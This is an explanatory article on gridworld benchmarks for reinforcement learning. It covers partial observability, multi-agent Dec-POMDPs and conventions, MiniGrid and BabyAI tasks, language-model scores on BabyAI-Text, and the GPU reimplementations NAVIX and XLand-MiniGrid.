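# Gridworld benchmarks for reinforcement learning and the study of cooperation

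## What a gridworld is and why researchers hide part of it

A gridworld is a small simulated world laid out as a board of cells. One or more agents, which are programs that act, occupy cells on the board, and on each step every agent takes one of a few actions, such as moving up, turning left, picking up a key or opening a door. Nothing happens between steps. A full description of the world at any moment is short because it only has to list which agent or object is in which cell. Gridworlds are a standard test bed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards rather than from a list of correct answers.

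Many gridworlds show an agent only part of the board, often just the few cells around it. Designers hide the rest because an agent that can see everything has little use for memory, and a partner can tell it nothing new. Two popular suites, MiniGrid and NAVIX, have only one agent in each environment, so they can test memory and exploration but not cooperation. Research on cooperation uses similar grids with two or more agents.

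### Learning from reward

At each step the world is in some state. On a grid, the state is the position and condition of everything on the board. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal all of the state or only some of it, chooses an action, and then collects a reward, a number that the designer has attached to what happened (1 for reaching a goal cell, say, and 0 otherwise). An episode is one run from the starting position to the end. The return of an episode is the total of its rewards, usually with a discount: a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step that passes before it arrives. The return is then

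r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting favours short routes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 if it arrives after three steps and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 if it arrives after nine.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed, and learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which plays many episodes, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and keeps each change to the policy small. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) used PPO because it had done well in some partially observable worlds when combined with a memory.

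### Acting on incomplete observations

If the observation gives away the whole state, the standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Once the observation leaves something out, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Formally it is a tuple, an ordered list of the parts that someone has to specify in order to define the problem:

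⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | a, s′) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a leads to state s′. γ is the discount factor.

Two different states can produce the same observation. A cell in a corridor, for example, looks the same on the way out as on the way back. A reactive policy uses only the current observation, so it has to treat the two visits alike. A recurrent policy also keeps a summary of past observations, which a neural network updates at every step using the latest action and observation. Reactive policies are easier to search through because there are far fewer of them. But Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction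 to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, and that they do well mostly where the history would not have helped.

### Several agents, one reward

Now put two or more agents on the board, give each its own observation, and pay them all the same reward. The model for this is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Amato's definition, with Ωᵢ for the observation sets, is the tuple

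⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

The table below explains each symbol and shows what it stands for in GridSmall, a tiny problem described in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024). In GridSmall, agents on a 2×2 board try to stand in the same cell.

| Symbol | In words | GridSmall with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | 2 agents |
| S | the set of states, with a probability for each starting state | 16 (four cells for one agent times four for the other) |
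| {Aᵢ} | each agent's set of actions | 5 each: north, south, west, east, stay |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | a move goes wrong half the time; staying always works |
| R | the reward that all agents share, given the state and everyone's actions | 1 when both are in the same cell, otherwise 0 |
| {Ωᵢ} | each agent's set of possible observations | 2 each: left column or right column |
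| O | the probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the state they led to | each agent senses its own column but not its row |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | the experimenter's choice |
| γ | the discount factor | the experimenter's choice |

With one agent, the model reduces to a POMDP. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history to its action.

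Training can use information that agents lack during play. In the most common arrangement, the training program may use any information, including the full state, but each agent must afterwards act on its own observations. Two multi-agent versions of PPO differ on this point. IPPO trains each agent separately, while MAPPO adds a shared evaluator during training that has more information than any one agent.

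### How hard the problem is

One basic question about a Dec-POMDP is whether any joint policy can reach a given average score in a given number of steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as anything in its class. It follows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The worst cases probably need doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential. The same question can be answered in polynomial time for an MDP, and the known exact methods for a POMDP take exponential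 rather than doubly exponential time.

Counting policies illustrates this. GridSmall has only four cells, and each agent gets one of two observations per step. Over four steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories, and a policy assigns one of five actions to each. That makes 5¹⁵ policies, about 30 billion, for one agent and about 10²¹ for the pair. Over six steps the pair has about 10⁸⁸ joint policies.

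The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues start from a puzzle known to be hard, which is to decide whether an n-by-n floor can be legally tiled, given some types of tile and rules about which types may sit next to each other. They turn this into a game that picks two positions on the floor at random. One agent sees only the first position, the other sees only the second, and each names a tile. The reward is 0 if the two tiles could belong to one legal floor and −1 if they could not. The agents avoid every penalty only if both policies contain the same complete legal floor plan, so finding the best joint policy solves the puzzle. A single agent that saw both positions would have a much easier task, because it could pick two tiles that fit together each time without any overall plan.

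NEXP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and many grid problems are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, study two robots that cannot see each other and have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. If each robot knows its own location and neither gets in the other's way, each can act optimally using only its current location and the time, without remembering the path it took.

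In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) measure how much memory improves agents' scores. One of their test problems is Dec-Tiger, which *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes as two agents in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Each agent gets noisy hints, and the two have to coordinate on opening a door. Over 20 steps, the best reactive policies that Sinha and colleagues found scored −31.77. The score rose to 27.63 with two memory states (one bit) per agent, and to 31.58 with three. The same bit helped much less in two problems with many more states, raising the score from 448.09 to 469.39 in a box-pushing task and from 50.47 to 52.36 in a task with Mars rovers. The number of states is evidently a poor guide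 to how much memory agents need.

### Self-play and conventions

Agents that learn together can settle on arbitrary agreements. These do no harm and go unnoticed in self-play, the usual way to train and test a team, because each agent plays with the partners it learned with. Cross-play pairs agents from independent training runs, where the agreements matter a great deal because each agent may have learned different ones.

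*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking and score 1 point if they choose the same one. Partners who train together soon agree on a lever and score 1 every time. Strangers can only pick at random, so they average 0.1. An agreement like this, which works only if both sides hold it, is called a convention. Doing well with a partner never met in training is called zero-shot coordination. Coordination problems can come from hidden information, but the lever game hides nothing, and its problem comes from having to choose between equally good options.

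Training can also settle on a bad convention. Sinha and colleagues give a two-player example in which matching on one option gives a reward of 2, matching on another gives 6, and a mismatch gives a penalty of 10. The players take turns choosing the best reply to each other. If both start out choosing the first option nine times in ten, they settle on it and stay there, because either player would lose by switching alone. If both start out favouring the second, they settle on that and get 6.

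### A corridor and one bit

In a small example, an agent called the mover starts in the middle of a corridor of seven cells. The goal is three cells to the left or three cells to the right, with equal probability. The mover observes only which cell it is in and whether the goal is there. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A partner that cannot move sees where the goal is and may send the mover one bit at the start.

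With the bit, the mover walks straight to the goal in three steps, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. Without it, the mover has to guess, and reaches the goal in three steps if the guess is right or nine if it is wrong (three to the empty end and six back to the other one). The average return is then (0.9³ + 0.9⁹)/2, or about 0.558, so the bit raises the average return by about 0.17.

Guessing this well requires memory. A reactive mover, which has one fixed move for each cell, reaches the left end, finds nothing, steps back, and then moves left again because that is its rule for that cell. It finds the goal half the time and otherwise never, for an average of 0.3645. One bit of memory, recording that the left end is empty, raises the average to 0.558. With a message from its partner, the mover no longer needs memory. It follows the message in the middle cell, and after that it can infer its direction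 from its position.

The value of the message depends entirely on what the mover could have found out, or learned in training, without it:

| What the mover sees | Where the goal lies | Best return without the bit | With the bit | Worth of the bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own cell | left or right, equal odds | 0.558 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| one cell further each way | left or right, equal odds | 0.604 | 0.729 | 0.125 |
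| two cells further each way | left or right, equal odds | 0.660 | 0.729 | 0.069 |
| three cells further each way | left or right, equal odds | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| its own cell | left nine times in ten | 0.695 | 0.729 | 0.034 |
| its own cell | always left | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the mover sees the goal from where it starts, so the partner has nothing to add. In the last row, the mover sees only its own cell, but after enough episodes it goes left anyway because it has already learned in training what the partner would tell it. In larger worlds too, agents can do as well without observing anything if the world is deterministic and always starts the same way. The bit also loses its value if there is no discount and no time limit, because arriving late then doesn't reduce the return.

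Goldman and Zilberstein's model also includes a penalty for sending a message, because doing so uses bandwidth or may reveal something to a competitor. In the corridor, the partner should send the bit only if the penalty is less than 0.17. If there is no penalty and messages reveal the full state, the robots should communicate all the time, and the problem returns to the easy class of MDPs. With a penalty, the robots must decide when to communicate, and the problem is in general as hard in the worst case as it was without messages.

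The corridor also involves a convention, because the bit could mean "left" when it is 1 or "right" when it is 1, and both codes earn 0.729 in self-play. If a mover from one training run is paired with a partner from another, their codes will clash about half the time. A mover that turns round when it finds an empty end then averages 0.558, exactly what it would have earned with no message. But a mover that learned with a reliable partner never met an empty end in training, so it may well not have learned what to do there. If it stays stuck, the average falls to 0.3645, and the pair would have done better to ignore the channel and guess.

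### Why such small worlds

Grids probably appeal to researchers who study communication mainly because they allow control over what each agent knows, and the corridor table shows how fine that control can be. Tao and colleagues do something similar with Battleship on a 5×5 board. The player learns only whether its last shot hit in one version, sees a record of all its hits and misses in another, and sees the ships as well in a third. If players with more information score no higher, the missing information was not limiting the others, so the world is useless as a test of memory.

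Information can also leak in ways that the designer did not intend. Goldman and Zilberstein call it indirect communication when one agent's actions change what another observes. If robots can see each other, a robot's choice of where to stand can act as a signal, even without a message channel. Researchers have to rule this out before they attribute success to a message channel, and on a board with only a few cells they can feasibly list every leak.

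Small boards also make behaviour easy to inspect. The corridor has two goal positions and two possible messages, so counting how often each of the four combinations occurs is enough to show which code a pair has learned. An experimenter can then flip the partner's bit. If the mover still goes the same way, the message did not affect its choice, however good the score.

For some problems a computer can find the best possible score, or at least an upper bound on it, which shows researchers how much a learning algorithm has left to gain. Exact methods, however, can handle only a limited number of steps. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, report that an earlier exact solver reached only six steps on a small two-agent grid and ten on box pushing. Their own method looks for good policies that use only the last few observations, and separately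 computes an upper bound by letting the agents see the true state every so often. On box pushing over 100 steps, they found a policy worth 2433.5 and showed that no policy can exceed 2453.4, a gap of under 1%. On the small grid over 20 steps, their best policy scored 14.69 against an upper bound of 17.13, which leaves the best possible score uncertain. For grids that a computer can't solve exactly, the designer can sometimes still work out the best score by hand, as in the corridor.

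The last advantage is that gridworlds take little compute, which matters because a single training run is weak evidence. Its result depends on the starting point, as in the example with the payoffs of 2 and 6, and on settings unrelated to the question. In a maze task, Tao and colleagues compared 64 and 256 parallel copies of the world with the same total amount of experience, and performance generally improved with more copies. They wrote their worlds in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to run in large batches on graphics processors, and could repeat one set of comparisons with 30 random seeds. Studying conventions takes even more repetition, because they only show up when agents from different runs are paired. Ten independent runs of the corridor give ten pairs of agents that trained together, which will all seem to perform very well, and ninety pairs that did not train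 together.

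## MiniGrid: a set of small single-agent tasks

MiniGrid is a Python library of gridworlds in which one agent has to reach a stated goal, such as a green square behind a locked door. It began at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, as groundwork for BabyAI, a project on teaching agents to follow written instructions. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) explain in *BabyAI* that they built their own grid because no existing one suited the language they had in mind, and that a 3D world would have needed too much compute. Their grid ran at over 3,000 frames a second on a laptop. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) write in *Minigrid & Miniworld* that the intended users were mostly graduate students, so they put simplicity and ease of modification first.

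The Farama Foundation, a non-profit for open-source reinforcement learning software, now maintains the library and has merged BabyAI's environments into it. Version 3.0.0 has 81 MiniGrid environments and 96 BabyAI ones, according to *Minigrid* in the documentation for EnvPool, a tool that runs many environments in parallel. Many of the environments are the same task at different sizes.

### Cells, objects and actions

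Each cell is empty or holds one object. The object types are wall, floor tile, door, key, ball, box, goal and lava, and each object is red, green, blue, purple, yellow or grey. The agent can walk onto empty cells, floor tiles, goals and open doors. It can also walk into lava, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Keys, balls and boxes block its path, but it can pick one up and carry it. A box may contain another object.

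The agent always faces in one of four directions and has seven actions:

- turn left
- turn right
- move forward one cell
- pick up the object in front
- drop the carried object in front
- toggle the object in front, which opens a door or a box
- done, which some tasks use to declare the goal reached

The agent cannot step sideways or backwards, so it has to use steps to turn. An action that is impossible in the current position, such as walking into a ball, has no effect but still uses a step. The worlds are deterministic by default, although an experimenter can make the agent's actions fail at random.

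### What the agent observes

An observation has three parts: a view of nearby cells, a number for the direction the agent is facing, and a line of text, called the mission, describing the goal. The view is egocentric, meaning it moves and turns with the agent. By default it is a square of 7×7 cells with the agent in the middle of the near edge, so the agent sees up to six cells ahead and three to each side, and nothing behind it.

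Three integers give each cell's object type, colour and state. The state matters for doors, where 0 means open, 1 closed and 2 locked. A grey wall is (2, 5, 0). The whole view is therefore 147 numbers, and the Farama Foundation's *Wrapper* page warns that they are codes, not pixels. An object the agent is carrying appears in the agent's own cell, so the agent never has to remember that it holds a key.

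Chevalier-Boisvert and Bahdanau's team write that walls and closed doors block the agent's view. The *API Reference* for a separately maintained copy of the library lists matching defaults, with a view size of 7 and the "see through walls" setting off. Designers can turn this setting on, and the example in the Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* does so, with a comment that this gives maximum speed. An agent in a world copied from that example can see into the next room, so researchers should check the setting before drawing conclusions about memory from a custom MiniGrid task.

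Wrappers, small pieces of code that sit between the world and the agent, can change what the agent receives. The Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus* page and neighbouring pages describe one that replaces the 7×7 view with the full grid (11×11 in a lava-crossing task), one that changes the size of the view, one that removes the mission text, and several that supply real pixels. Researchers can use these to run the same task with and without hidden information, a comparison Tao and colleagues made with Battleship.

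### One episode of DoorKey

DoorKey is one of the best-known tasks. Its mission is always to use the key to open the door and then get to the goal. In the smallest version the grid is 5×5, including the outer wall, and a layout might look like this, with A for the agent, K for the key, D for the locked door and G for the goal:

```
# # # # #
# K # . #
# . D . #
# A # G #
# # # # #
```

The agent starts facing right, towards the dividing wall. It can see the key and the door from there, but not the goal, because the wall and the locked door hide the other room. The quickest solution takes nine steps.

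| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn left | the agent faces up, towards the key |
| 2 | forward | it is next to the key |
| 3 | pick up | it carries the key |
| 4 | turn right | it faces the door |
| 5 | toggle | the door unlocks and opens, and the goal comes into view |
| 6 | forward | it stands in the doorway |
| 7 | forward | it is in the second room |
| 8 | turn right | it faces the goal |
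| 9 | forward | it reaches the goal and the episode ends |

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page gives the reward as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

for a success and 0 for a failure. With a limit of 250 steps, the nine-step solution earns 1 − 0.9 × 9/250 = 0.9676. An agent that wanders about and arrives after 200 steps earns 0.28, and one that arrives on the very last step earns 0.1. NAVIX's developers object to this formula because the reward depends on the time as well as on the state and action.

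The same nine steps would earn only 0.838 if the limit were 50, so scores from tasks with different limits are not comparable. A score is also not a success rate, since an agent that solves a large maze every time may average 0.65 because the maze takes many steps to cross.

The hard part of DoorKey is getting the first reward. An untrained agent that picks among its seven actions at random has a 1 in 40 million chance of choosing these nine in order. Its real odds of success in a 5×5 grid are far better, because many longer sequences also succeed within 250 steps. The odds worsen quickly as the rooms grow, and the largest version is 16×16.

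### What the tasks test, and which need memory

Most MiniGrid tasks test one or more of four abilities: exploring when rewards are rare, remembering, following instructions, and coping with layouts that change between episodes. The last column of the table shows whether a reactive policy is enough for each task. Except in the Memory row, these entries are judgements based on the rules, not experimental results.

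| Task | What the agent has to do | What it mainly tests | Is a reactive policy enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | reach the goal in a bare room | that the learning code works | yes |
| GoToObject | go to a named object and choose "done" | following instructions | yes in the smallest room, probably |
| DoorKey | fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | exploration | probably, in small rooms |
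| MultiRoom | pass through a chain of rooms to the goal | exploration | possibly, since open doors mark the way it came |
| KeyCorridor | find a hidden key, then the locked room | exploration | memory should help, to avoid searching a room twice |
| Memory | match an object that it saw earlier | memory | no |

In Empty, an agent can always reach the goal by moving forward and turning right when there is a wall ahead. This rule takes the agent clockwise along the walls, and the goal is in a corner, so it works for any room size and starting position. A high score on Empty is therefore not evidence of memory, even though the task is formally a POMDP.

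GoToObject in a 6×6 grid is nearly as easy. The free area is 4×4 cells, so every object is at most three cells to the side of the agent, and the agent can always bring the target into view by turning in place. The mission text is part of every observation, so this task doesn't require memory either.

The Memory task tests whether an agent can remember what it has seen. According to the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent sees an object in a small room, then walks down a narrow hallway to a fork with an object at each end. Touching either object ends the episode, but only the one that matches the first object earns a reward. An agent that has forgotten the first object can only guess, so it succeeds half the time and its average return is a little under 0.5. Results near that figure suggest that the agent's memory isn't working, even if it has learned to walk down the hallway.

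A common way to encourage exploration when rewards are rare is to give the agent a bonus for going where it has seldom been. One of MiniGrid's wrappers does this, giving 1 for the first visit to a cell, 1/√2 (about 0.71) for the second, and so on. This works well if every episode uses the same layout. If the layout is new each time, nearly everything the agent meets is unfamiliar, so the bonus stops distinguishing good exploration from bad. *Rank the Episodes* (Zha, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared several learning methods on MultiRoom and KeyCorridor. A bonus of this kind did as well as the paper's own method on an easy KeyCorridor task, but failed on a MultiRoom task with seven rooms of size 8.

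Their method, RAPID, scores whole episodes instead of single cells. An episode scores well if it repeats few states, visits states that have been rare in training so far, and earns a reward. RAPID stores the best episodes and trains the agent to imitate them. On the hardest KeyCorridor they tried, it was the only method to reach the goal within 20 million steps, although its return was only 0.473, against 0.934 on the easy version. On a MultiRoom with twelve rooms of size 10, it averaged 0.644 over five runs, with very little spread. That maze is much bigger than the library's own MultiRoom tasks, which stop at six rooms in the Farama Foundation's *Multi Room* list. Because the reward shrinks on long routes, a return of 0.644 probably means the agent nearly always succeeded. When Zha and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated states from the score, the return fell to 0.001.

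**Changing layouts.** Most tasks generate a new layout every episode, so an agent can't do well by memorising a route. A wrapper can instead limit the layouts by cycling through a fixed list of random seeds. With only one seed, the agent can memorise a route, like the mover in the corridor whose goal was always on the left. The Farama Foundation's *MiniGrid Documentation* also lists 22 environments whose layouts come from wave function collapse, an algorithm that builds new mazes, dungeons and offices by recombining patterns from a small example.

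### BabyAI: instructions in a made-up language

BabyAI adds a richer set of missions to the same grid. Its instructions use Baby Language, a small part of English with a formal grammar. The four basic commands are to go to an object, pick one up, open a door, and put one object next to another. An object's description may include its colour and its position relative to the agent, as in "the door on your left". The words "and", "then" and "after you" join commands into longer ones. The language allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions. A program checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction and accepts any object that fits the description.

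Instructions don't list every step. If the agent has to pick up a box in a locked room, it must work out that it needs a key, and that it may have to move a ball out of the way first. Some instructions also require memory. After "go to the red ball, then go to the blue key", the grid looks no different once the agent has visited the ball, so it must remember which half of the task remains. Putting one object next to another, by contrast, leaves a visible result.

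The original BabyAI had 19 levels that draw on 13 skills, such as navigating a maze, ignoring irrelevant objects, unlocking doors and understanding sequences of commands. The first level, GoToObj, requires only crossing a room, because the room contains one object and the agent can ignore the instruction. BossLevel requires all 13 skills. A hand-written bot can solve every level and stands in for a human teacher. It works only from its memory of the cells it has seen, so it uses no information that an agent couldn't have.

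In the 2018 experiments, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a network with memory to imitate the bot, using a million demonstrations per level, and tested it on 512 episodes. It succeeded in at least 99% of episodes on every single-room level and in more than 95% on most of the mazes. The exceptions were SynthSeq (87.7%), GoToImpUnlock (87.2%) and BossLevel (77%), which combine mazes with sequences of commands or with doors that the agent must unlock without being told to. Because every episode has a new layout and instruction, these success rates also measure how well the network generalises.

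The bigger finding was that learning took a lot of data. To reach 99% on GoToRedBall, in which the agent walks to a red ball in one room, the network needed 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations. PPO, which learns from rewards, needed 261,000 to 334,000 episodes. PutNextLocal, in which the agent puts one object next to another in the same room, took 245,000 to 323,000 demonstrations or 2.2 to 2.7 million PPO episodes. The team concluded that teaching by real people would become practical only if learning took at least a thousand times less data.

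Training first on an easier level helped only for some levels. GoTo, where the agent goes to a named object in a maze, took 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations to learn from scratch. Training first on the one-room version cut this to between 183,000 and 216,000, but training first on a maze with only one object raised it to between 444,000 and 602,000. This is probably because the one-object maze can be solved without reading the instruction, so the network learned to navigate and ignore the text.

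### Language models in the text version

Language models can play BabyAI through BabyAI-Text, which describes the agent's view in phrases such as "a grey ball 1 step right". *BALROG* (2024) uses it as one of six games for testing language models, alongside much harder ones such as NetHack. GPT-4o had the highest BabyAI score on BALROG's own results page in 2024, completing 97 of 125 missions (77.6%) across five tasks of 25 episodes each. Most models did worse when they also received an image of the grid.

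Scores like these have a wide margin of error. BALROG gives ±3.7 points for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI's *BALROG* page notes that some models have as few as five runs per task. With five runs on each of five tasks, or 25 missions, the margin would be about ±8 points for a model with GPT-4o's success rate.

Two studies from September 2026 have more recent results. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four of BALROG's BabyAI tasks and on two other text games. It scored close to the maximum on the other two games but not on BabyAI. They then gave the model a hand-written tracker that records what the agent has seen and where unseen objects could still be. The model could query the tracker for an object's possible locations or for a map, which substantially improved its BabyAI results. A different tool, which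 warned the model about invalid moves, made little difference, probably because Sonnet rarely made any. Difficulty keeping track of hidden cells therefore seems to have held Sonnet back, although people who knew the rules built the tracker, and stronger models have come out since.

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested models that had to pick each action without writing out any reasoning. They compared Jev, a commercial model that makes choices but never produces text, with two open models on 250 missions, 50 for each of five types of instruction.

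| Player | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Jev | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8% |
| BabyAI's bot | 100% |

Jev completed half of the "go to" missions and 2% of the "put next to" ones. It chose the same action as the bot 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on. The models got stuck. Jev went forward on 64% of its steps, against 6% for the bot, and after the first step nearly all of these moves ran into a wall or an object and changed nothing. Jev's input at each step was its last three observations, so once all three were the same, the input repeated and Jev gave the same answer. Only 2,497 of 21,764 steps involved an input that it had not already answered. The reactive mover got stuck in the same way at the empty end of the corridor, with a slightly shorter memory.

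The low scores were partly due to the standard prompt, which doesn't explain that walking into an object has no effect. When Deußer and colleagues used BALROG's instructions, which do explain this, Jev's score rose only to 25.6%. These results are much lower than GPT-4o's from 2024, but the models, prompts and ways of answering were all different, so the gap doesn't show that models have got worse. The results are best read as a measure of quick choices made without reasoning.

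*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) uses the text version to test three skills separately: predicting what an action will do, planning a sequence of actions, and breaking an instruction into smaller goals. This makes it easier to see which of these a model does badly. *PriorZero* (2026) uses the text version to train a single agent on 18 BabyAI levels at once, combining a language model's suggestions with a learned model of how the world behaves.

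### How widely researchers use it, and why it has one agent

MiniGrid's GitHub repository had 2,311 stars (user bookmarks) and 632 copies in 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Besides exploration, researchers have used MiniGrid to generate training mazes that get harder as the agent improves, study agents that adapt quickly to new tasks, infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and test planning under partial observability. Its makers have also tried moving agents from MiniGrid to Miniworld, a 3D library with nearly the same commands. Most of this work does not involve cooperation.

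MiniGrid's code is written for a single agent. The environment stores walls, doors, keys and goals as objects in the grid's cells, but it keeps the agent's position, direction and carried object as three separate values, with only one of each. The example in the Farama Foundation's tutorial puts the door and key into the grid with one kind of command, then sets the agent's position and direction directly on the environment.

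MiniGrid supports only one agent. To add a second, the program would need not only another triangle on the grid but also a way to accept two actions per step, produce two views, and show each agent in the other's view. It would also need rules for what happens if both agents try to enter the same cell or pick up the same key. Multi-agent grids in MiniGrid's style, such as CoGrid, had to add these rules, and the choice of rules affects what the agents can learn about each other.

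## NAVIX and XLand-MiniGrid: the same kind of world on graphics processors

Pignatelli, Liesen and colleagues (2024) report in *NAVIX* that reinforcement learning agents often need between ten million and a billion steps of practice. They timed one agent learning in MiniGrid at about 3,100 steps a second, at which rate a billion steps takes more than three and a half days. NAVIX, their rewrite of MiniGrid, cuts this time by running the simulation on a graphics processor (GPU). XLand-MiniGrid does the same for a much more varied set of tasks. Both suites still put only one agent in each world.

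### Why ordinary processors hold training back

MiniGrid runs on a computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, while the agent's neural network usually runs on a GPU. At every step the CPU updates the world and sends the observation to the GPU, which computes an action and sends it back. The amount of data is small, but each round trip takes time.

Running many worlds at once spreads that overhead over more steps. Gymnasium, the standard interface to MiniGrid, can do this by starting several Python processes, but they all wait for the slowest one at each step. According to *PufferLib* (2024), this method scales badly above about 1,000 synchronisations per second on each processor core. A MiniGrid world can run faster than that, so coordinating the processes may take longer than simulating the worlds.

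One remedy is to write faster code for the CPU. EnvPool runs worlds on many processor threads in C++, which is much faster than Python, but developers have to translate each Python environment by hand, according to *EnvPool* (2022). EnvPool now includes translations of every MiniGrid and BabyAI task.

Faster simulation doesn't remove the round trips, though. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) reports a test with the video game Pong on a single GPU. With random actions and no learning, a C version ran 60 million steps a second, a Rust version 122 million and a JAX version 275 million. With PPO training the same network in each case, the C and Rust versions both ran about 0.85 million, and the JAX version ran 35.5 million. Doubling the speed of the CPU simulation didn't speed up training, so the bottleneck was elsewhere, most likely in the traffic between the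 CPU and GPU. JAX's lead over the C version grew from under 5 times to about 42 times because its simulation and learning both ran on the GPU.

### How JAX runs thousands of worlds at once

A JAX programmer writes a function that advances one world by one step. JAX's `jit` function compiles it for the GPU, and `vmap` converts it into a function that advances a whole batch of worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the state of the door is a single number. A batch of 2,048 worlds has a row of 2,048 such numbers, which the GPU updates in one operation. The door opens in every world where the agent faces it, holds the key and has chosen "toggle", and stays as it was in the others.

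If the agent is also written in JAX, the compiler can turn the worlds, the network and the learning algorithm into one program that can run thousands of steps without going back to the CPU. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this arrangement Anakin.

The GPU is fast because it does the same thing to every number in the row, so two worlds cannot take different paths through the program. Where ordinary code would use an "if", the batched program computes both outcomes for every world and keeps the one that applies. This wastes computation, sometimes a lot of it. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues explain in *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) that choosing a room layout at random in each world would mean building every possible layout and discarding all but one, so users pick a layout before the run starts.

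Compilation added between 3 and 45 seconds in the tests that included Pong, which hardly matters in a long run but is a nuisance when checking a small change.

### NAVIX's design

NAVIX uses the entity-component-system model, a pattern from video games. An entity is a thing on the grid, such as the player, a wall, a key or a door. A component is a property that different kinds of entity can share. A door has a position, a colour and a state (open or closed), while the player has a position, a direction and a pocket for what it carries. A system is a function that acts on all the entities together.

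The systems correspond closely to the parts of a POMDP. One carries out the agent's action and another applies the world's own dynamics, and together they implement the transition probabilities T. Others produce the observation and the reward, and one determines when the episode ends. A researcher can replace one system without changing the others. Replacing the 7×7 view with the full grid, for instance, turns the POMDP into an MDP.

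The biggest difference for a programmer is in how the world moves forward. MiniGrid's `step` command takes an action and changes a world stored inside the environment object. JAX needs functions whose output depends only on their inputs, so NAVIX's `step` takes three inputs and returns a new record:

`step(timestep, action, key)`

The timestep holds the full state of the world, the number of steps so far, and the latest observation, action and reward. The key is a seed for random numbers, unrelated to the keys that open doors. The same three inputs always produce the same result, so an experimenter can save a timestep, change one action and see what difference it makes.

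### What NAVIX copies and what it leaves out

NAVIX keeps MiniGrid's actions, its view, its three codes per cell and its task names. Pignatelli and colleagues list 41 environments, and *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library of JAX environments from many suites, includes the same number. The environments in NAVIX come from nine families, including Empty, DoorKey, FourRooms and KeyCorridor. NAVIX leaves out MultiRoom, the BabyAI missions and the Memory task, which is MiniGrid's clearest test of whether an agent remembers anything. XLand-MiniGrid has its own version of the Memory task in five sizes.

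NAVIX also changes the rewards. In MiniGrid, the reward for reaching the goal falls from nearly 1 to 0.1 as the steps run out, while NAVIX always gives 1. Walking into lava ends the episode with a reward of 0 in MiniGrid and −1 in NAVIX. Lava is therefore no worse than running out of time in MiniGrid, but the penalty in NAVIX gives an agent that has not yet found the goal a reason to avoid lava, and perhaps also the gap that leads past it.

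Scores from MiniGrid and NAVIX are not comparable. An agent that always reaches the goal on step 200 of 250 scores 0.28 in MiniGrid and 1 in NAVIX.

### Is MiniGrid's reward a mistake?

Pignatelli and colleagues changed the goal reward because MiniGrid's version is non-Markovian, meaning that it doesn't depend only on the current state and action. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that rewards are Markovian, and the team suggests that violating this assumption might call past MiniGrid results into question. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) raises the same objection and instead gives a large bonus at the goal and −1 for every other step.

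The objection is correct if "state" means only what is on the board, but the reward is Markovian if the state also includes a clock. MiniGrid is normally a POMDP, which may hide part of the state from the agent, so a hidden clock is in principle no more of a problem than a hidden room. The objection is stronger for experiments that show the agent the whole board and use an algorithm that treats the board as the complete state, as *Topological Experience Replay* does.

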